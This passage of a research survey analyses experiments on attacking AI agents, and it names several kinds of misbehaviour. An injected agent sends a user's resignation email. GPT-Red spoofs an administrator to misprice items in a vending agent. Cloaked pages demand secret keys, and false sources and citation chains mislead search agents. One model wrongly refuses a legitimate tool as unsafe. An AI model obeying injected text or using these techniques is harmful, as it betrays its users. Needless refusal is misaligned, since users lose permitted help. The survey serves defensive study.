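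Syros and colleagues compared MUZZLE's instructions with the hand-written templates from WASP, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues. MUZZLE's instructions succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%) and the templates in 6 of 30 (20%). The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a working instruction succeeds again, and the chance of finding one was much lower. The result does suggest that the instructions' earlier successes were not just luck.

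Revision roughly doubled the number of complete successes in the 55 runs, but most of the gain came early:

| Revisions allowed | Complete successes in 55 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 18 |

Each attempt also included the smaller trials in step 3, so these numbers understate how often the attacker queried the target's model. One successful run, which Syros and colleagues present as typical, took about 15 minutes. *Conartist* (2026), which adapts MUZZLE to a different set of tasks, limits it to three attempts per case. Under the same limit, 16 of the 18 successes here would still have occurred.

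Syros and colleagues also switched off revision and tested the parts of the system separately, using an attack meant to add a stranger to the repository. They combined three ways of choosing where to place the instruction with three ways of writing it. The only combination that worked was MUZZLE's own choice of placement with its own rewritten instruction, which succeeded in two of five runs. Some of the alternatives failed for simple reasons. For example, one always used the title of an issue, which was too short to hold the instruction.

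Five runs is also a small sample. In the main experiment, the complete system never succeeded on this same goal before its first revision, so a difference of two successes could easily be due to chance.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

MUZZLE uses ordinary language models with no special training in attacks. Reinforcement learning can train a model to attack by rewarding it when its output succeeds, which makes it produce more output of that kind. An attacker trained this way can apply what it learned from thousands of earlier attacks to a new target.

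OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker for Atlas, the company's browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target and returns a full record of the target's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft based on that record, repeating the process several times before submitting a final version.

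In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies the company's human testers had missed. The post shows that such attacks are possible but gives no success rates.

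Several research groups trained attackers of their own in 2026, with different kinds of feedback:

- *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses two signals, namely whether the agent carried out the planted action and whether it still finished the user's task. A real attacker can often observe the first, but would usually know the second only in a private test setup.
- *PISmith* (2026) trains its attacker on a single yes-or-no signal for each attempt, with no view of the target's internal workings.
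- *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each target model and lets it write eight injections for each of 108 test cases.

OpenAI published a much larger effort in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They used self-play, in which the attacker and defenders train against each other.

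In each round, the attacker receives a harmful goal and one place it may edit, such as a single search result. It usually also sees the user's latest message. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if the final draft works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

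Early in training, the attacker wrote simple orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender continued from that text as if the reasoning were its own. Ye and colleagues independently discovered this type of attack, and it fits their finding that models judge who is speaking largely by how the words sound.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

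GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and dealt with customers over Slack. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It aimed to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order something worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three goals by using false metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. An attack practised in simulation worked on the real agent, though this was only one system and the attack arrived as a message, not a web page.

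OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against the new model was below 4%. All the human attacks from the competition failed, though one was wrongly graded as a success at first. A test using only these fixed attacks would have given GPT-5.6 a perfect score.

The 4% is probably also favourable to GPT-5.6, because the model had trained on attacks by the same attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in several collections that OpenAI had kept out of training, depending on the collection. OpenAI had selected some of these for their strength.

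### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker may tune an instruction on one model and have a different model read it. Korgul and colleagues found that 89% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, while only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. They conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

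Much of that asymmetry arises because the two models were vulnerable to different numbers of attacks. GPT-5 was vulnerable to 80 and DeepSeek-R1 to 273, and 71 attacks worked on both, which is 89% of GPT-5's total and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. If the two models had unrelated weaknesses, about 35 attacks would have worked on both, so their weaknesses overlap a good deal. However, the researchers used the same templates on every model and did not tune them to any. The figures therefore show how far the models share weaknesses, but not how well an attack tuned to one model would transfer to another.

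Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. These attacks often worked poorly on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. When the researchers trained against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks.

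They also reused attacks from GPT-Red's training against other versions of GPT. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, which is consistent with Korgul and colleagues' advice to start with the strongest target. Syros and colleagues ran MUZZLE separately against each model, so their results don't show whether attacks developed against one model work on another.

An author can therefore gain by tailoring instructions to one model, but loses part of that gain if a different model reads them. This makes it valuable to know which agent is visiting.

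### How a site recognises an agent

Some agents identify themselves to websites through the user-agent header, a line of text in a request that names the visiting software. This header is easy to fake, so some agents also provide stronger proof of identity. According to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, ChatGPT's agent signs its requests using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. Any site, including a hostile one, can use the signature to identify the agent.

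Agents that don't identify themselves may still be detectable. Cloudflare reports that its systems classified all the undeclared crawling it observed from the AI search company Perplexity as automated. But Cloudflare handles traffic for many sites, so it can compare a visitor with more traffic than an attacker with one server can.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), the study behind the cloaking attack in *AI Agent Traps*, gives examples of signs that a single server can check. Automated browsers often set a flag that scripts on the page can read, some agents run as browser extensions with recognisable files, and some fill in forms instantly. Most of these signs show only that the visitor is automated. For identifying the model behind the agent, Zychlinski points to LLMmap, which sends chosen questions to an application and compares its answers with those of known models. To use this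 technique, a web page would have to get the agent to answer the questions.

Zychlinski tested the idea with one website and Cursor, a coding agent, running in turn on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who opened the site saw ordinary documentation for programmers. When the server detected an agent, it sent a different page, with a demand that the agent prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer, followed by the usual documentation.

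Zychlinski reports that the attack succeeded in all cases but does not state the number of runs, so the result could rest on as few as three. He also reports no comparison with an uncloaked version of the page. The page might have fooled the agent just as well if it had been shown to every visitor, in which case the cloaking only kept people from noticing the attack.

A month later, the security company SPLX published *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), which described two demonstrations that relied only on the user-agent header. In the first, an invented designer's site showed human visitors a normal portfolio but gave AI tools a page accusing her of sabotage and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

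The second demonstration used five invented job candidates. One candidate's page showed AI visitors an inflated CV, and Atlas gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the CVs that people saw, she got 26 points and came last. The other four candidates got the same scores both times, which makes it more likely that the changed CV caused the difference. SPLX reports no repeat trials, and it sells products that defend against this kind of attack. Neither the profile nor the CV contained an instruction, so both are content attacks delivered by cloaking.

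These demonstrations show that cloaking works against real products, but they do not measure how often a server would misidentify its visitors. They also use very little of the information a server could collect about a visitor. Zychlinski showed the same page to three different models, and SPLX wrote one false version for AI visitors in general. Neither tailored the text to a particular model the way MUZZLE or GPT-Red would.

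### Knowledge of the target or more attempts

An adaptive attacker may do better because it has information about the target or because it makes more attempts. MUZZLE's advantage over the WASP templates combines both effects. GPT-5.5's improvement when it could test its drafts does too, since testing gave it extra attempts as well as information about the target.

TRAP gave tailored messages no more attempts than untailored ones, so the extra clicks came from knowing the task. Wallace and colleagues let an attacker query a defender a fixed number of times, either with independent drafts or by seeing the defender's response to each draft before writing the next. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw the responses, and this advantage tended to grow with the number of queries. The earlier calculation with 200 independent drafts may therefore underestimate how often an author who learns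 from failures would succeed, though this test used chat messages and not web pages.

Even then, the attacker might have been learning what works on models in general. A stricter test would give two attackers the same number of attempts, one with feedback from the real target and the other with feedback from a different model, then compare them on the real target. The test with nine defenders comes closest to this, and its results suggest that at least part of what an attacker learns is specific to one model.

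The attackers in these experiments also had access that a web author would not:

| Attacker | What it could see | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Korgul and colleagues' templates | Nothing, or only the user's task | One run per message and task |
| MUZZLE | Every exchange between the agent and its model | Up to six full attempts, plus smaller trials |
| OpenAI's attacker for Atlas | The target's full reasoning and actions | Several simulated runs per attack |
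| GPT-Red | Usually the user's latest message, and sometimes a full record of the target's run | A limited number of queries per attack |

Someone who installs an open-source agent can record its exchanges with its model, as MUZZLE did. This is much harder with an agent that runs on a company's servers. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas could read reasoning that OpenAI does not show outsiders, and the company counts this access as an advantage over real attackers.

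The researchers also made sure that the target would encounter the planted text. Korgul and colleagues put it on pages that the task required, and Wallace and colleagues inserted it directly into a tool's output. By contrast, someone who plants text on the open web cannot be sure that the target will see it. The sandbox for MUZZLE restored every site to its original state between runs, whereas a failed attempt on a live site may leave traces that someone notices. Real products also have safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. Wallace and colleagues left such safeguards out of their competition test of GPT-5.6 and acknowledge that this makes the attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

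An attacker needs much less access to plant a finished instruction than to develop it. On the code-hosting site, the forum and the classified advertising site, the best place MUZZLE found for the instruction was a comment or reply, which any registered user can post.

A web author can also learn from real visitors. If an instruction tells agents to visit a second page on the same site, the server's records show which of them did. This is the same kind of yes-or-no signal that trains the attacker in *PISmith*, but the author gets only one per visit and has to wait for the next agent to arrive.

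## Experiments with misleading content that contains no instructions

Experiments with false statements are harder to score than experiments with planted instructions, because an agent that repeats a false statement may only be reporting what it found, as its user asked. Researchers have used quite different criteria for deciding whether an agent was misled.

### The argument of Attacks by Content

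Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. He compares two notices on a website that sells airline tickets for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises a 90% refund after three days. A filter might catch the instruction to ignore competitors, but a false refund offer can win the same sale using only information.

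The argument rests on three premises:

1. Agents act on what they read.
2. A false statement can get an agent to do what an instruction would.
3. Nobody can reliably tell false statements from true ones by their wording alone.

If all of these conditions hold, a filter that looks for commands will miss the lie. Only outside evidence can expose it, so Schlichtkrull recommends automated fact-checking.

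Schlichtkrull tested whether false statements work on agents by running 19 models on 60 scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios and he edited them by hand. Each model received a user's task and a misleading text, and was asked whether to pass the information on to the user. The average rate of yes answers was 88.6%, and individual rates ranged from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for several other models.

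These rates are hard to interpret because the test included no truthful texts. A model that passes on everything relevant would score close to 100% even if it treated true and false claims alike. Passing on a claim is also less consequential than buying something because of it. The rate also depended on the prompt. Grok 3 passed on 91.7% of the texts with a plain prompt and 65.0% with the official prompt from its maker, xAI, which warns against trusting sources blindly. When Schlichtkrull deleted the warnings, the rate rose only to 70.0%, so something else in the official prompt caused most of the drop.

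The results by topic suggest that the third premise is too strong, because some lies are easy to recognize. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare texts and seven of the ten finance texts, using only the text and its own knowledge. One of the finance texts advertised steady returns of 8% to 12% a month, which would compound to between about 150% and 290% a year. The charity texts got through 99.5% of the time, probably because an appeal from a fake charity can read just like one from a real charity. The premise is more convincing for carefully written lies, and an author who can test drafts on a copy of the reader would learn to write those.

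Schlichtkrull did not run a command filter on his texts. A filter that detects only commands will miss a plain false statement almost by definition, but attackers don't always write plain statements. One of his examples begins by asking whether the reader is tired of booking flights for "your user". A filter could flag that question for addressing an agent, even though he classes it as data rather than an instruction.

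### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that turn one question into many searches and then write a report with citations. Such agents seem hard to reach with misleading content because an attacker cannot know the searches in advance.

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same few pages. For example, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

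Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. A page with high recurrence already ranks for many of the agent's searches, so anyone who can comment on it can reach many users who ask about the topic without having to get a new page to rank. The 176 questions consisted of 16 questions and ten rewordings of each, which makes the overlap in retrieved pages less surprising.

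For each system and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had come up most often in earlier runs. GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage promoting an invented product or business, then shortened it to about 13 words. One read, "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine." Although "choose" is grammatically a command, it is ordinary advertising language and isn't directed at AI agents in particular.

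The researchers' software added these sentences to the search results before the agent received them, so the sentences were never posted online. It did this only when the search had already returned the chosen page. The agents saw a search snippet of about 25 words for each page, and the planted sentence came at the end of the chosen page's snippet.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
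| Runs in which the planted sentence reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Those runs in which the report named the invented entity | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All runs in which the report named it | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The success rate of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract counts only the runs in which the sentence reached the agent. No report named an invented entity in the other runs.

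Success also depended on the topic. When the sentence reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Questions about weight-loss supplements never brought up the chosen page, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results. In a separate test with 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts, the planted text reached Co-STORM 99 times, and 46 reports (10%) named a nonexistent compound.

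A search snippet is a favourable place for planted text, because 13 words make up about a third of it. So Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a planted passage of about 130 words at the end. They compare the results with the table above and find little change for Co-STORM. But the test with whole threads planted text on three pages per topic, and the table is for one. The fairer comparison is with their snippet test on three pages:

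| Reports naming the entity when the text reached the agent | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Whole threads | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

Reading the whole page lowered the rate by 9 to 12 percentage points. Dilution by the surrounding text may have a larger effect than this, because the planted passage in the threads was ten times as long as the planted sentence in the snippets, and longer text tended to work better on Co-STORM. In a test on cancelling a Comcast internet contract, Co-STORM named the invented service in 15% of exposed runs with 8 planted words, 72% with 13 and 100% with 21. In the main test, the rate with 13 words was 41%. Each of these figures comes from at most 33 runs, so small differences between systems or topics mean little.

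The attack has not been tried on commercial agents, because doing so would require publishing the false text. Zhang and colleagues could only count the agents' citations. Sites with user-written content supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research, so a planted comment would probably have a much better chance of reaching Google's agent.

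### False sources modelled on the real results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, ran an experiment closer to the case of an AI that writes its own misleading pages. They wrote 44 questions asking for a recommendation, 11 each about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and paired each question with a false claim about a named brand. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer recommended the brand, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor.

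GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false sources. For each question, its prompt contained the top seven real search results, including up to 1,500 characters of text from each page. The prompt described the job as building test attacks for a sandbox and asked the model to:

- match the depth and credibility of the real results, without looking like a template or too polished
- keep the background facts true and falsify only the claim about the brand
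- follow the structure of the attack in question
- use the vocabulary of the field, such as "clinicians" for health
- invent plausible web addresses and names without impersonating real institutions.

People chose the questions, the kinds of attack and where the false pages would appear in the results. They also reviewed all 528 sources and varied the phrases, dates and author names that the model kept repeating. They renamed brands that turned out to exist, and fixed or regenerated files that did not follow the required structure. They cut hedges that the model had added unprompted, such as "alongside other options", which weakened the claim. In two sources they toned down the wording for ethical reasons.

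This content is not agent-authored in the strict sense, because the model did not choose the goal or the victim and published nothing. It also never saw how an agent responded to its text. It did study competing content and write something to fit in with it, which an AI author on the open web could also do. The study did not test the unedited drafts, so it is unclear how much the human editing helped.

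Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attack conditions. In the attack conditions, the agent's first search always returned the planted material at the top of ten results.

| Condition | What the agent found | Average success | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A neutral page with a hidden order to present the brand as established | 0.3% | 2.3% |
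| Hidden claim | The same page with false evidence in the same hiding places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A search summary praising the brand, above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One source with invented credentials | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three different kinds of source that agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

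In the clean runs, no model recommended any of the brands. The first two rows differ only in the wording of the hidden text, so comparing them helps test Schlichtkrull's view that a false claim can succeed where a command fails. Across all models, the instruction worked in 2 of 572 runs and the false evidence in 14. This supports his view, but 8 of the 14 successes came from Gemini 3 Flash, and hidden text of either kind rarely worked on the other models.

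Success rates varied even more by model than by kind of attack. Overall rates ranged from zero in 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude often pointed out that the planted sources might be coordinated and based its answer on the other sources.

GPT-5.4-mini also did well, with a rate of 0.8%, but possibly for a different reason. It averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it already knew. That works for password managers, where a model knows the established products, but it worked badly in a smaller test about add-ons, called skills, for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. When three false sources recommended a skill that did not exist, GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the command to install it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it was overcautious when there was no attack, wrongly dismissing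 OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of false sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged authority up to three times made little difference. The copies pushed out as many honest results as the different sources did, so the increase must come from the apparent agreement and not from the loss of honest pages. Being swayed by such agreement is the mistake described earlier in the calculation about independent sources.

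Moving the three false sources down the list had no statistically significant effect, although with about 44 runs per position the test could have missed a moderate one. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested only the top position, in an artificial miniature internet. One convincing false article in that position badly misled frontier models, even though they could also reach correct sources.

Some failed attacks still influenced the answer. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it moved towards the attacker's goal. In 15.0% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in the clean run. Part of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, because the score also rose that much in 2.5% of the failed attacks with hidden instructions.

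GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. To check the judging, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 assess a sample of the answers, and the two judges agreed completely. They also had Claude rewrite a sample of the attacks and tested these on GPT-5.4-mini, which still resisted nearly all of them. This is weak evidence about whether the writing mattered, since almost none of the original attacks had worked on GPT-5.4-mini either. Testing the rewritten attacks on Gemini would have been more informative.

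### Filling the search results with synthetic pages

The attacks described so far used a handful of texts to promote one chosen product. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied what happens when synthetic pages outnumber real ones. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a standard search dataset and used Google to collect a pool of ten real web pages for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a cheap model that a content farm might use, write 20 pages per question. They added one of these to each pool per round, which raised the synthetic share from zero to two thirds.

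The experiment used two kinds of generated page. For the quality spam, the model acted as a search specialist and combined several of the real pages into one article, including distinctive keywords from them. For the adversarial pages, it wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the real pages, then replaced facts with plausible errors. A stronger model judged 67% of the quality spam correct, compared with 52% of the real pages and 38% of the adversarial ones.

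Two rankers chose the top ten pages from each pool. One was BM25, an old and widely used formula that scores pages mainly by the words they share with the search query. The other was GPT-5-nano itself.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Quality spam in BM25's top ten | Quality spam in the model's top ten | Adversarial pages in BM25's top ten | Adversarial pages in the model's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
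| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Both rankers favoured the quality spam, since a ranker with no preference would have filled 67% of its top ten with synthetic pages in the last round. Accuracy fell slightly with BM25, from 68.2% to 67.7%, and rose slightly with the model ranker, from 68.4% to 70.2%. Yu and colleagues still worry about the loss of variety among sources. Twenty articles that one model assembled from the same ten pages look like twenty sources, but they can't correct an error that the ten pages share.

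The adversarial pages did far worse than the quality spam, but the experiment can't show that their errors were the reason. The quality spam also drew on pages that Google had already ranked highly and contained keywords chosen to raise its ranking. A fairer test would change only the key fact in the quality spam and rank it again. Chen and colleagues' false sources were closer to this, with true background and one false claim.

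There is also no good evidence that the adversarial pages harmed the answers. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues describe as degradation. But accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% from round to round with the model ranker, which let almost no adversarial pages through. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited an adversarial page, even when BM25's results included some.

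### Where generative engine optimization becomes manipulation

Much of Yu and colleagues' quality spam was more accurate than the pages it displaced, and none of it contained planned deception. Many businesses now do something similar under the name of generative engine optimization.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treated the practice as an optimization problem and showed that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in a model's answer. Chen and colleagues cite two newer systems that automate the practice, one of which uses agents that improve their own methods. Zhang and colleagues found only anecdotes and case studies to support marketers' claims that the practice raises their clients' profits.

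The same optimization techniques can promote true or false claims. If a shop measures its coffee grinder at 70 decibels and lists the figure in a clear table, it helps agents whose users want a quiet grinder. If it lists 60 decibels instead, the page is just as easy to cite, but the user gets a noisy grinder. Zhang and colleagues used such techniques to polish their passages about businesses that did not exist.

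False facts are the simplest form of misleading content, but a page can also mislead an agent about who is making a claim. An agent can discount a shop's praise of its own grinder, but has no reason to if the shop poses as a satisfied customer or an independent laboratory. The forged authority and synthetic consensus in Chen and colleagues' study mainly work this way, and would be deceptive even if the product were good.

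Selection and tone are harder to judge. All advertising is selective, and the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* shows how much truthful selection can sway a decision. Confident wording may persuade a model without giving it any evidence, but nobody is obliged to write timidly. A reasonable test is whether the page would still persuade if the agent's user knew how it was made. The fake customer fails this test, unlike the decibel table. A shop that ran 20 noise tests and published only the best result would probably fail too, although every word on its page is true.

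Schlichtkrull describes fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card, whose descriptions warn human buyers away so that only bots will be fooled. The listings are deceptive, but many people would sympathise with the aim of tricking bots that buy up stock. Such a listing could also fool an agent shopping for someone who has done nothing wrong. Schlichtkrull suspects that people have fewer qualms about deceiving an agent than a person, and expects such listings to spread.

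Companies that sell optimization often measure its success by citations, which can overstate its influence. Whenever Co-STORM retrieved the page with the planted sentence, it cited the page, but only about half of those reports named the invented entity.

### Whether models prefer text written by models

An AI author might have an advantage over people even without trying to manipulate anyone, if models favour model-written prose. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), later published in PNAS, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between items described by a person and items described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the items with model-written text, for both products and scientific papers. Laurito and colleagues warn that this could amount to discrimination against people wherever AI agents make economic decisions.

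Models seem to prefer model-written text in general, not just their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data from *AI-AI Bias* and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing, which could have given an author a reason to use the same model as its reader. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models that judged summaries also preferred generated ones to human ones, including those by other and smaller models.

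Models may choose model-written text, such as a product description, because it is clearer or otherwise better, rather than because they are biased against people. People also prefer such text in some settings. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had revised, especially for clarity. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants chose abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% each for wholly human and wholly generated ones.

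Quality does not fully explain why models favour generated text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers rated unlabelled stories by people and by models about equally on most measures, but a model rating the same stories strongly favoured the generated ones. Its ratings must have rested on something the human readers valued less, such as a familiar style. This result comes from stories, so it may not apply to product pages.

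A search system also has to return a page before an agent can read it, and the evidence on whether these systems favor model-written text is mixed. Many modern search systems use a trained model to match pages to queries by meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared such systems before and after training on examples of relevant pages. Before this training, the systems did not consistently rank either model-written or human-written text higher. Training on MS MARCO, the dataset that Yu and colleagues drew their questions from, consistently moved model-written text up the rankings. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that relevant pages in the training data share surface features with model-written text, and the systems learn to rank pages with those features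 higher.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that systems that match words instead favoured human-written documents when people had written the queries. BM25 is one such system, but it favoured the quality spam in Yu and colleagues' experiment, probably because the researchers had told the model to include keywords. An AI author or a person with a list of keywords could do the same.

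Any advantage a manipulator gets from style alone should also shrink as more honest sites use models to write their pages, because it would then apply only against pages still written by people.

### The difficulty of getting a page ranked

None of these experiments required the attacker to get a new page ranked on a live search engine. Schlichtkrull put the false text directly into the prompt. Chen and colleagues replaced the top one or three results, and *The Synthetic Web* placed its false article first. Yu and colleagues' rankers selected from at most 30 pages per question, without the other signals a commercial search engine can use, such as links from other sites.

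Chen and colleagues' citation chain worked 37.2% of the time on average when all three false pages were in the search results. If an attacker had a 5% chance of getting them there (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one), the overall success rate would be below 2%. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spend more than $80 billion a year on ordinary search engine optimization, which suggests that good positions are hard to get.

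Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using pages that already ranked, but they assumed, without testing, that the other steps of a real attack would succeed. A real comment would have to survive the site's moderators until the search engine indexed the page again. For the snippet attack, the search engine would also have to pick the planted sentence for its short excerpt of a long thread. However, they placed the text at the end of each page, where agents are most likely to cut it off, so a comment that other users had voted to the top might work better.

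Chen and colleagues' false pages faced somewhat weak competition because paywalls and blocked downloads reduced about 30% of the genuine results to a snippet. On the live web, honest publishers can also correct a false claim or improve their own pages in response.

The models that wrote the misleading content in these experiments also had less information about their targets than an AI author could have. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one set of false sources for all 13 models, and GPT-4o-mini tailored its sentences to a topic, not to a particular agent. Neither revised its text after seeing a target's response, whereas MUZZLE and GPT-Red did this with instructions. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash suggests that knowing which model will read a page would help an author a lot, but these experiments did not test whether false evidence tailored to Claude would work better.

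## Experiments in which agents write for other agents

In the experiments described so far, one attacker wrote for a target that only read. On the web, rival authors respond to one another, and an agent that reads a page may then write something that other agents read. Experiments with several authors or readers can test the effects of these interactions, but they differ in how much the agents decided. In some, people wrote the manipulative text and the agents only displayed it or passed it on, while in others, people gave an agent a goal and let it choose the wording. A false accusation on a forum at Microsoft is the closest any of these experiments comes to an agent deciding by itself to mislead another.

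### The prisoner's dilemma among manipulating sites

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, put up pages advertising invented cameras and books, then asked two AI search products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations. Some pages contained a hidden instruction to mention only the product on that page. In one test with two similar cameras, Bing recommended both every time when neither page contained the instruction. When one page did, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other, but only because it left the other camera out of many of its answers.

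Nestaas and colleagues then used four competing listings and varied how many of them attacked. However many of the others were attacking, a listing did better if it attacked too. But when all four attacked, each did worse than when none did. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Here is a version with two shops and invented numbers, which give each shop's recommendations per 100 requests:

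| | Shop B stays honest | Shop B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A stays honest** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 80 |
| **Shop A attacks** | A 80, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If shops A and B are both honest, the AI recommends each of them in 50 out of 100 answers. If only A attacks, A gets 80 recommendations. If B attacks, A gets 10 by staying honest and 30 by attacking. B faces the same choice, so both attack and get 30 each. In the other 40 answers, the AI recommends neither shop. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often did this when it read several attacks at once.

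People wrote all of these attacks, so no agent chose to manipulate anyone. The requests also named the researchers' website because the pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search.

Real shops compete month after month, which could make honesty the better strategy. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as a prisoner's dilemma that repeats forever. Suppose each shop in the table stays honest until the other attacks, then attacks every month after that. A shop that attacks first gets 80 that month and 30 every month afterward, while staying honest would get it 50 every month. If it values next month's recommendations at a fraction *d* of this month's, staying honest is at least as good as attacking when 50 ≥ 80(1 − *d*) + 30*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.6.

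With these numbers, a defence that blocks half of all attacks makes honesty harder. Attacking an honest rival is less profitable, bringing in 65 on average, but retaliation also hurts less, because two attacking shops now average 42.5 each. So the required *d* rises to 0.67. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks* similarly concludes that capping success rates does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. It suggests making attacks more expensive and rewarding sites for long-term good behaviour. My numbers assume that attacks cost nothing, which is close to true for a hidden sentence.

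To retaliate, a shop must also know who attacked it. Nestaas and colleagues showed that an instruction on one page could promote a different page. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when the instruction was on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page with the instruction.

### Ranking contests between language models

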